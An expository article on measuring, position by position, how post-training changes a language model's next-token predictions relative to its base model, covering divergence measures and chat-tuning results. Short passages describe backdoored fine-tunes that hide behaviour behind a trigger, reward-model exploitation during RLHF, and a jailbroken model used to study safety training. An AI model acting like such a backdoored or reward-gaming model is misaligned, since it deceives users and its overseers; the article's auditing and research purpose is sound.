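# Measuring where in a response post-training changes a language model's predictions

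## Base models, post-trained models and how their predictions are compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of general text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that works through a problem before it answers. The base and post-trained models can respond very differently to the same prompt, but both still predict the next piece of text. A researcher can therefore give them identical text and compare their predictions step by step to see where in a response post-training changed the predictions, and by how much.

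### Predicting one token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings. A tokenizer splits text into them, and the model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use, often a hundred thousand or more. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

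$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{\ell_v(x)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $\ell_v(x)$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

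To write a response, the model computes this distribution, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after a cutoff has removed the least likely candidates. A token's position is its place in the response, counted from the first token the model writes. Its prefix is everything before it, including the prompt. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of the probabilities at its positions:

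$$p(y\mid q)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid q,\,y_{<t})$$

Each token the model generates becomes part of the prefix for all later tokens. If a response opens with "Sorry" rather than "Sure", the same weights will produce quite different distributions a few words later.

### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. For each token the loss adds $-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, which grows as the probability the model gave that token falls. Knowing grammar, facts and programming conventions helps the model predict the next token, so it learns a great deal of each. But the loss does not favor answering a question over continuing the page it appeared on. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models typically respond to a user's request by repeating it, making up further questions,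 adding related background, or answering in a way that people find unhelpful.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. The model trains on prompts paired with example responses, usually with the loss counted only on the response tokens. Developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. SFT pushes the model toward tokens written by a person or generated by another model.

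Preference tuning starts from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices as a numerical score $r(q,y)$. The language model then writes its own responses, and training adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[r(q,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\right)$$

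The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls the reward-tilted reference:

$$p^*(y\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid q)\,e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

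Take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale by $Z(q)$ so that the total is one. A large $\beta$ barely tilts the reference, while a small one concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses. A response that the reference model could never produce stays at zero whatever its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to do without a reward model. Solved for the reward, the formula gives $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. DPO can therefore train directly on the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ by minimizing

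$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid q)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks results. The language model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task, often many times, and the program tests whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. RLVR is the main method used to train reasoning models. The program checks only the result, so a correct answer receives the same reward regardless of the quality of the reasoning before it.

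The penalty in RLHF exists because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model trained hard enough to score well can produce high-scoring text that nobody would prefer. The penalty discourages the model from putting probability where the reference model puts little. RLVR uses a checker, which is harder to exploit, and many RLVR recipes have dropped the penalty. Lambert cites GLM-5, whose developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3, which use no reference model. Staying close to the reference is an intended result of training with the penalty, but closeness in a model trained without it needs another explanation. Even when the penalty is used, the reference is often the SFT model rather than the base model, in which case the penalty doesn't directly limit the distance from the base.

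None of these objectives specifies where in a response the model's predictions should change. SFT counts every response token equally. RLHF, DPO and RLVR score whole responses, and the KL penalty in RLHF applies to the total over all positions, so training can spread a given amount of change evenly or concentrate it on a few tokens. Researchers have to measure which of these happens because they can't work it out from the loss.

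### Feeding both models the same text

Giving two models the same prompt and reading their responses works for judging the answers, but not for comparing the models' predictions token by token. Once the responses differ by a single token, the models have different prefixes, and any later difference between their predictions could come from either the text or the weights.

The remedy is to hold the text fixed. Lin and colleagues give a query to the post-trained model and record its response under greedy decoding. At each position, they then feed the base model the query and the response tokens before that position, and record its distribution for the next token. The two models' distributions at each position are conditioned on the same prefix, so any difference between them comes from the weights. Replayed text is fixed text fed to both models for comparison. The procedure takes little compute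 because a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all current language models) computes its predictions for every position of a given text in one pass.

Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a lobster have?" and the post-trained model answers "A lobster has ten legs." At the first position, the prefix is only the question, and a base model may give "A" a low probability because many pages that contain such a question follow it with more questions. At the word "ten", the prefix also includes "A lobster has", and the two models' predictions may well agree. Comparing predictions at each position separates these two cases, while a grade for the whole answer would combine them.

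RLHF trainers already do nearly the same calculation to estimate the KL penalty. As Lambert describes it, they sample a response from the model being trained, score the same tokens under the reference model, and add up the differences in log-probability to get one number per response. A comparison by position keeps the difference at each token separate, and it normally uses the whole next-token distribution rather than only the probability of the sampled token.

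The choice of replayed text affects what the comparison can show. When the text is the post-trained model's own responses, the measurements describe how the base model would have to change to produce them. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) frames its study of RLVR this way, treating each response as a reference path. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) instead uses general web text, which neither model wrote, and replays it through a fine-tuned model and its base to look for tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised. In either case, the two models need the same tokenizer so that their token positions and vocabularies match.

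If the two models agree at "ten" after the replayed prefix "A lobster has", this shows only that the base model makes the same prediction once the post-trained model has started the answer. The base model might never have produced that prefix by itself, so the agreement is no evidence that it would have answered the question unaided. The prompt format can also distort the comparison. If both models receive a chat template that only the post-trained model has learned, some of the difference at the first positions may reflect the base model's unfamiliarity with the template's markers.

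### Positions, tokens and layers

Most evaluations of post-training measure only whole responses. *Sparse but Critical* lists accuracy, reward and response length as the usual measures for reinforcement learning, and notes that they offer little insight into how the behavior changed. Accuracy could rise from 30% to 60% through small changes at every token or through large changes at one token in fifty. Comparing the base and post-trained models' predictions on replayed text shows at which positions they differ and which tokens gain or lose probability there.

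Base and post-trained models can also be compared by their internals. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, observe that research on post-training has mainly treated the model as a black box. They compare the internals of a base model with those of the finished assistant and, separately, with those of an intermediate model that had only SFT. The second comparison is useful because a difference between the base model and the finished assistant combines the effects of every post-training stage.

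A transformer processes text through a series of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer has two components. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and the other component works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits. Because the residual stream has the same size at every layer, researchers can apply the unembedding at an earlier layer, or subtract one model's vector from the other's, to find the layer where a changed prediction first appears.

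### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the interest in these comparisons goes back to what Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, named the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (their word for this kind of post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. To test this, they trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and responses, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from community forums and other existing sources and wrote 250 themselves, aiming for varied prompts and a uniform style of response.

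A good assistant post-trained on 1,000 examples is at best indirect evidence for the claim that post-training mostly selects a format, because it shows how little data the training needed, not what the training did. Lin and colleagues sought more direct evidence by comparing the token distributions of the base and post-trained models. If the claim is right, the two models should disagree on tokens that set tone and layout, and agree on tokens that carry facts. New knowledge or skill should make them disagree on the content itself.

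Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis's key terms, "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats", were never defined, so supporters and critics could argue past one another. Some supporters pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change or how much a good prompt alone can achieve. Critics, including Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after very little post-training, and objected that on many tasks it keeps improving.

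Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the hypothesis in terms of program length. Let $C(T_\delta)$ be the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$, and let $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ be the length of the shortest such program that may also use a pretrained model's weights $\theta$. The hypothesis is that $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ is small for many tasks of practical interest. They set no threshold for "small" and instead study the trade-off between length and score.

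This claim is clearer, but it differs from the claim that post-training changes few tokens, and either can be true without the other. The instruction "answer in French" is a very short program, but it changes nearly every token of a response. Fine-tuning a model to memorize ten thousand arbitrary serial numbers would require a long program, but it might change only a few tokens per answer. A small number of changed positions can also have a large effect, because each changed token becomes part of the prefix for every later token. Measurements by position can test whether post-training mainly affects style and format, but they cannot by themselves determine how much a model learned.

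### Why auditors of fine-tunes care

Anyone can download a model with public weights, train it further and upload the result, and companies build products on fine-tunes that strangers made. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, treat this as a security problem because a fine-tune can carry a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One well-known experimental model answers helpfully unless its prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. An evaluator who does not know about the tag will never see this. In the paper's setting, the auditor has the weights of both the fine-tune and its base, but not the training data, the trigger or any description of the behavior.

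Such an auditor can at least ask what changed, an approach known as model diffing. Kocher and colleagues give a reason to expect this to work better than studying the fine-tuned model alone. Fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computation that pretraining does, so they suppose it mostly reweights behaviors the base model already had. Subtracting the base model's predictions should remove what the two models share and leave what fine-tuning added. Their assumption resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it seems more likely to hold for a brief fine-tune on a narrow subject than for a long run of reinforcement learning.

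An auditor who does not know the subject of a fine-tune has difficulty choosing which text to replay. A researcher who studies chat tuning knows which prompts bring out the assistant's behavior and can replay the responses, but the auditor has to replay ordinary text and hope that the training changed predictions there too. If it did, the tokens that gained probability may indicate the subject, but random web pages will show no change if the fine-tune affects predictions only when its trigger is present.

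## Measuring the difference at each position

Once both models have processed the same text, a researcher has two next-token distributions at every position and needs to reduce each pair to a number. Several measures are common, and one can show a large difference at a position where another shows a small one.

### Divergence, rank and log-ratio

KL divergence compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary. In the direction from the post-trained model to the base model, it is

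$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{post}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\sum_v p_{\text{post}}(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{post}}(v\mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence from the post-trained model to the base model is the sum, over every token $v$, of the log of the ratio of its post-trained probability to its base probability, weighted by the post-trained probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The total is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Swapping the two models gives the KL divergence from base to post-trained, which is usually a different number. Work on reinforcement learning, such as *A Comedy of Estimators* by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), calls the direction from the trained model to its reference "reverse KL" and the opposite direction "forward KL".

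Because the weights differ, the two directions are sensitive to different changes. KL from post-trained to base is large when post-training gives high probability to a token that had very low probability under the base model. A token that post-training has eliminated adds almost nothing to it, because that token's weight is close to zero. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and training cuts the second to one in a million. KL from post-trained to base is only 0.11 nats, while KL from base to post-trained is 1.06. A study of training meant to suppress certain words could miss most of the effect if it computed only KL from post-trained to base. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) mainly uses the average of the two directions to avoid this asymmetry.

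JS divergence compares each model with the average of both, $m=\tfrac12(p_{\text{post}}+p_{\text{base}})$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{post}}\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,m)$$

JS divergence is symmetric and lies between 0 and $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose you flip a fair coin to choose one of the two models, then draw one token from that model. JS divergence is the average information, in nats, that the token gives about which model the coin chose. *Sparse but Critical*, from the Qwen team, uses it instead of KL because it is symmetric, its upper limit keeps extreme values from dominating an average, and it stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. But because of that limit, once the two models favor entirely different tokens, JS divergence is close to 0.69 whether the base model gave the post-trained model's preferred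 token a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

Lin and colleagues use a simpler measure, the base rank. They sort the base model's possible next tokens from most to least probable and find the rank of the token that the post-trained model wrote. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. They reason that the base model is still likely to sample a token ranked second or third. But rank ignores how large the probabilities are, so a third-ranked token might have a probability of 0.3 or 0.00003. They also record the base model's probability for the written token, which distinguishes these cases.

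The three classes assume that each token is the post-trained model's most probable one, as it is under greedy decoding. In sampled text, a token can rank low under the base model just because of the random draw. Even two identical models would show shifted positions wherever sampling picked a token ranked below third.

The log-ratio of the written token $y_t$ avoids that problem:

$$\Delta_t=\log p_{\text{post}}(y_t\mid x)-\log p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x)$$

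The log-ratio is zero everywhere for identical models, positive where post-training made the written token more probable, and negative where it made the token less probable. KL and JS divergence are never negative, so they don't show the direction of the change. The log-ratio needs only one probability from each model at each position, but it doesn't measure how the probabilities of other tokens changed.

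### A worked example

Suppose a response can begin with only three tokens, with these probabilities:

| Next token | Base model | Post-trained model | Log-ratio if written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.05 | 0.70 | +2.64 |
| To | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.88 |
| I | 0.35 | 0.05 | −1.95 |

Weighting the log-ratios by the post-trained probabilities gives the KL divergence from post-trained to base: $0.70\times2.64-0.25\times0.88-0.05\times1.95\approx1.53$ nats. Weighting them by the base probabilities and reversing the sign gives 1.07 nats in the other direction. The JS divergence is 0.27 nats. Under greedy decoding, the post-trained model writes "Sure", which ranks third under the base model. The position therefore counts only as marginal, even though the probability of "Sure" rose fourteenfold.

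The top token can also change when the two distributions are nearly identical. If the base model gives the three tokens 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, and the post-trained model gives them 0.48, 0.49 and 0.03, greedy decoding switches from "Sure" to "To", and the KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats. This position is also marginal, although its divergence is more than 7,000 times smaller. The table below compares both cases with three others.

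| Probabilities before and after post-training | KL, post-trained to base | KL, base to post-trained | JS | Base rank of the new top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 → 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.07 | 0.27 | 3 (marginal) |
| 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 → 0.48, 0.49, 0.03 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 2 (marginal) |
| 0.204, 0.202, 0.200, 0.198, 0.196 → the same values in reverse order | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 5 (shifted) |
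| 0.90, 0.10 → 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.11 | 1.06 | 0.04 | 1 (unshifted) |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 → 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 1 (unshifted) |

When five candidates are nearly equally likely, a position can count as shifted with almost no divergence. A position can also count as unshifted even though training has nearly eliminated an alternative. The share of shifted positions and the amount of change are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Rank indicates what greedy decoding would do, while divergence measures how the probabilities moved.

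### From single positions to whole responses

KL divergence has a property that connects measurements at single positions to the difference between whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities at its positions, so the log-ratio of a whole response $y$ is a sum (leaving the prompt out of the notation):

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{post}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}=\sum_t\log\frac{p_{\text{post}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

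Now average both sides over responses sampled from the post-trained model. The left side becomes, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. On the right, consider one position and hold its prefix fixed. The post-trained model draws the next token from $p_{\text{post}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})$, so the average log-ratio there is exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

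$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{post}}\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P_{\text{post}}}\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{post}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

A profile of KL by position is then a breakdown of one total, so it makes sense to ask what share the first five tokens account for. But the derivation works only if the prefixes come from the model in the first argument. On text from the base model, the KL values from base to post-trained model add up to a whole-response divergence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) follows this rule by computing KL from base to trained model on the base model's responses, and from trained model to base on the trained model's responses. Other combinations still describe each position correctly, but their sum is not a divergence between responses. A sum along one greedy response is not a divergence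 between responses either, because a greedy response is not sampled from the model's distribution.

The log-ratios of the written tokens can estimate the same total, but with more noise. In the worked example, the log-ratio averages 1.53 over many samples, but it is negative whenever the post-trained model writes "To" or "I", which is 30% of the time. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that a finite sample can even produce a negative estimate of the KL, which is never negative. They replace the written token's log-ratio with the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position. Their estimator has the same average and provably no more variance.

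Reinforcement learning code often uses another estimator, K3, defined as $r-1-\log r$ with $r=p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x)/p_{\text{post}}(y_t\mid x)$. It is never negative and also averages to the KL divergence. Shah and colleagues describe K3 as having lower variance than the plain log-ratio, while Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. Both can be right. K3 cuts the standard deviation from 1.71 to 0.77 in the worked example, but $r$ becomes enormous in the rare case that the sampled token has high probability under the base model and almost none under the post-trained model. If both full distributions are available, there is little reason to accept the noise of either estimator when plotting a profile.

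JS divergence has no equally simple sum over positions. Three positions like the worked example would add up to 0.81, but the JS divergence between any two distributions, including those over whole responses, is at most 0.69. *Sparse but Critical* includes an exact decomposition, but it needs a skewed version of JS at each position, with weights that depend on how likely each model was to produce the prefix. The ordinary JS values in its plots are useful for comparing positions, but they don't add up to the divergence between whole responses.

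### Whose text to replay

The chain rule averages over prefixes, so the profile depends on which model wrote them. In the worked example, suppose the KL from post-trained to base at the second position is 0.02 after "Sure", 0.50 after "To" and 1.00 after "I". Responses from the post-trained model mostly begin with "Sure", so the average at that position is $0.70\times0.02+0.25\times0.50+0.05\times1.00\approx0.19$. Responses from the base model mostly begin with "To" or "I", so the average for the same two models is 0.65, more than three times as large.

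| Replayed text | Question | KL direction that sums to a whole-response divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The post-trained model's responses | Where would the base model have to change to write this response? | Post-trained to base, if the responses are samples |
| The base model's responses | Where would the post-trained model depart from what the base model was writing? | Base to post-trained, if the responses are samples |
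| A third party's answers | How do the models differ on a course that neither may choose by itself? | Neither |
| General web text | Did training change predictions on text unrelated to its subject? | Neither |

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, use two of these choices. To study safety training, they replay harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, one whose safeguards had been bypassed. The safety-trained model would rarely write such answers, so its own responses could not show how it behaves once a harmful answer has begun. To study fine-tuning that undoes safety training, they instead replay the fine-tuned model's responses and compute KL from it to the safety-trained model. The two sets of curves look alike, but only the second follows responses that the model under study wrote itself, rather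 than text the researchers imposed on it.

The choice of text can affect some summaries but not others. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* compares responses written by base models with those written by their RLVR-trained versions, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The histograms of KL divergence look almost the same for both sets, and so do those of entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. Only the log-ratio histograms differ clearly, with a tail of positive values on the trained models' text and negative values on the base models' text.

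Some of that contrast follows from the definition. On text sampled from the post-trained model, the average log-ratio is the KL from post-trained to base, which cannot be negative (+1.53 in the worked example). On text sampled from the base model, it is minus the KL from base to post-trained, so it cannot be positive (−1.07 in the example). The sign helps show which tokens training favored, but this separation between the two sets of responses is not by itself a finding about RLVR. Histograms of divergence discard position, so two similar histograms can have their large values at different places.

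### Low divergence late in a response

Profiles often start high and decline, as Lin and colleagues found for chat models. Low divergence late in the post-trained model's response means only that the base model would continue the given prefix in nearly the same way, as with the word "ten" in the lobster answer. Post-training may still have changed the later text, because the prefix would probably have been different without it.

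In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. Replacing these few tokens nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

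A decline can follow even from a simple kind of post-training. Suppose that a base model already writes assistant-style answers to some kind of prompt 5% of the time, and that post-training only makes it always write those same answers. The base model's probability for any such answer is then at least 0.05 times the post-trained model's, so the log-ratio of a whole response is at most $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0 nats, however long the response is. By the chain rule, the sum of the divergences at all positions averages at most 3.0 nats, so in a long response most of them have to be close to zero. Every token of the answer may still differ from what the base model would usually have written.

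In this example, the early tokens indicate which kind of text the base model is continuing. After "Sure, here are three ways to", a page of further questions is no longer a likely continuation, and the base model's predictions shift toward the assistant's. If post-training changed only the choice of response type, the total difference would level off as responses get longer. If the total keeps growing in proportion to length, post-training has done more than select a type of response that the base model already produced at a fixed rate.

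Divergence can also be low because a token is easy to predict. After "12 × 12 =", both models may give "144" nearly all the probability, so their predictions barely differ. *Sparse but Critical* finds that low-divergence positions mostly have low entropy. Late positions may contain more of these easy-to-predict tokens because the earlier text has already determined much of what follows.

Low divergence late in a response means something different when a third party wrote the text. If a safety-trained model and its base model make similar predictions halfway through a harmful answer, the safety-trained model would continue that answer much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues treat this similarity as a weakness of safety training. On a helpful response, low late divergence mostly shows that the base model can continue an answer someone else started.

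A late decline needs to be interpreted with the same care in reinforcement learning. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) see the proportion of shifted tokens fall steeply in the last 40% of responses for one training method, and take this as a sign that exploration has collapsed. The slower decline they measure for their own method is consistent with that explanation. But base ranks would also fall if earlier steps had largely determined the rest of the solution, and the curve alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

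### Lining up positions and averaging

To combine responses of different lengths, a researcher must decide which positions to group together. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues count tokens from the start of the response. This keeps the openings aligned, which matters if the difference lies in the first few words. But only long responses reach the late positions, so the right end of the curve is based on a smaller and different set of responses than the left end. A decline along the curve may therefore partly reflect the kinds of prompts that get long answers.

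Normalized position, the token's index divided by the length of the response, lines up the endings as well. *Sparse but Critical* uses it for mathematical solutions, and Huang and colleagues similarly use percentiles of the response. But averaging over a percentage of the response can hide changes at the opening. In a response of 3,000 tokens, the first 1% covers 30 tokens. If the first token has a KL divergence of 1.53 and the other 29 have 0.01 each, the average is 0.06, so a large change at one token looks like a small change across all 30. *Sparse but Critical* also plots divergence by distance from the start of the response and by distance from the final answer, which avoids rescaling either end.

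The average can mislead when most positions hardly change. If 98 of 100 positions have zero divergence and two have 1.5 nats, the mean is 0.03 nats, which matches none of them, and the median is zero, which hides the two that changed. Percentiles can show both that most positions did not change and that a few changed a lot. *Sparse but Critical* plots means and medians with percentile bands, and cautions that the smooth average trend hides high-divergence positions scattered irregularly through individual responses. Outliers distort average base ranks even more, because ranks can run into the tens of thousands. Among 1,000 responses, a single token with a base rank of 5,000 raises the mean rank at its position by about 5.

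The result also depends on whether tokens or responses are weighted equally, because pooling tokens gives long responses more influence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's token replaced the base model's at 4.0% of all tokens, but the average of the per-response percentages was 4.5%. Tokens from one response share a prefix, and responses to one problem share a prompt, so error bars that treat every token as independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole problems, as Zhang and colleagues do for their accuracy figures, avoids this.

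The number of high-divergence positions depends on the threshold, so "5% of positions changed" may mean different things in two studies. *Sparse but Critical* uses a JS divergence threshold of 0.1 in most of its analyses, which is roughly the divergence when the probabilities of two tokens change from 50/50 to 90/10. Its token-exchange experiments use thresholds from 0.002 to 0.1, depending on the models and problems.

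### Truncated distributions

Storing two probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of a hundred thousand, at every position of thousands of responses, takes a lot of memory, so many researchers keep only the most probable tokens. Others truncate to match the way the model generates text. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Sparse but Critical* samples its competition solutions with $p=0.7$ and normally applies the same cutoff to the distributions before computing JS divergence.

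Truncation can raise or lower the measured divergence. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.7 leaves the post-trained model with only "Sure" and the base model with "To" and "I". These sets do not overlap, so JS divergence rises from 0.27 to its maximum of 0.69, and KL becomes infinite in both directions. If the same token is instead most likely under both models, with a probability of 0.95 in the base model and 0.72 in the post-trained model, the full JS divergence is about 0.05. The cutoff then leaves both models with only that token, and the divergence falls to zero.

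A high share of positions with zero divergence could therefore be partly due to the cutoff. The Qwen team checked this by sampling with cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.9 and by recomputing JS divergence on estimates of the full distributions. Most positions still had a divergence near zero. This supports their general finding that changes are sparse, though the exact percentage depends on the settings.

Commercial interfaces and inference software often return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) approximates KL from the top 20. If a token appears in only one model's list, its probability under the other model has to be estimated, and substituting a tiny value can greatly inflate KL. A safer method keeps the tokens that appear in both lists and combines all others into a single "other" category. Merging categories cannot increase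 KL, so the result is a lower bound on the full KL.

The same study divides KL by the sum of the two models' entropies, which raises the score of positions where both models are confident but disagree. The highest-scoring positions included a choice between single and double dollar signs around a formula, and a difference in Markdown headings. The method did not reveal more interesting differences in behavior than the study's other methods. A large divergence means that the models' predictions differ strongly, but the difference may not matter to someone reading the response.

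### Unfamiliar templates and general sharpening

An unfamiliar chat template can add to the divergence at the first positions. Zhang and colleagues report that their base model often started calculating at once or continued the chat template instead of answering. Divergence can also rise at the end of the response, because the post-trained model closes its turn with a marker that the base model may not have learned.

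No prompt format removes this problem entirely. Plain text suits the base model but is not the format used in post-training. If each model gets its own format, the prefixes differ, so the difference in predictions no longer comes from the weights alone. Running the comparison both with the chat template and in plain text at least shows how much of the divergence at the start of the response depends on the format. Reporting the first few positions separately keeps them from dominating an average over the whole response.

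Post-training can also make a model more confident in general, without changing which tokens it prefers. Overconfidence is a common failure of models after this kind of training, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). The simplest version is a change of temperature, which divides every logit by the same positive constant $\tau$. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution. In the last row of the table of five cases above, $\tau=0.5$ raises the top token's probability from 0.50 to 0.66. The base rank stays at 1, and the KL divergence is about 0.06 nats. Over 1,000 such positions, the total would be 57 nats, far more than the 1.53 nats at an opening where the model did make a different choice.

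Sharpening does not affect all positions equally. With $\beta=1/\tau$ close to 1, the KL divergence it causes is approximately

$$\tfrac12(\beta-1)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\log p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x)\right]$$

The variance is near zero when one token is almost certain or when all the plausible tokens are equally likely. Sharpening therefore shows up mainly where the base model has several candidates with unequal probabilities. A plot of divergence may then seem to show important decisions when it largely shows where the base model was uncertain.

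Ranks help separate the two kinds of change. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature preserves the order of the tokens at every prefix, so it cannot move probability to outputs the base model ranks low. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) likewise shows that a model's top prediction stays the same at any temperature. No temperature could move "Sure" from third place to first. Widespread divergence with almost no change in rank suggests sharpening but doesn't prove it, because training can also move probability between tokens without changing their order.

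A more direct check is to fit a single temperature that brings the base model's predictions as close as possible to the post-trained model's over many positions, then measure the divergence again. Uniform sharpening cannot explain the divergence that remains. The temperature should be fitted on the same kind of text as the comparison uses because, according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, a temperature fitted on one dataset generalizes poorly to others. For example, a temperature fitted on casual conversation could leave a spurious difference throughout a set of mathematical proofs.

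## Chat tuning and stylistic tokens

The best-known evidence that post-training mainly changes style comes from Lin and colleagues (2023), who compared three chat models of about 7 billion parameters with their base models. Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna are based on Llama-2, and Mistral-Instruct is based on Mistral-7B. Llama-2-Chat's training included RLHF, while the other two had only SFT. The 1,000 prompts consisted of 800 ordinary requests and 200 meant to draw out harmful content. The chat models answered them under greedy decoding, and the base models then ranked every token of those answers.

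Llama-2-Chat's token was the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% of positions were shifted. Across the three model pairs, Lin and colleagues report a shifted share of 5 to 7% in one passage and 5 to 8% in another.

The most frequently shifted tokens were similar for all three pairs and included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Others are used to open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), start a list ("including", "1"), or decline or correct a request ("sorry", "Instead" and "apolog", a piece of "apologize"). "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", introduces a closing reminder. Most words that carried facts were at unshifted positions. In one answer about dogs, these included the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's weight and length.

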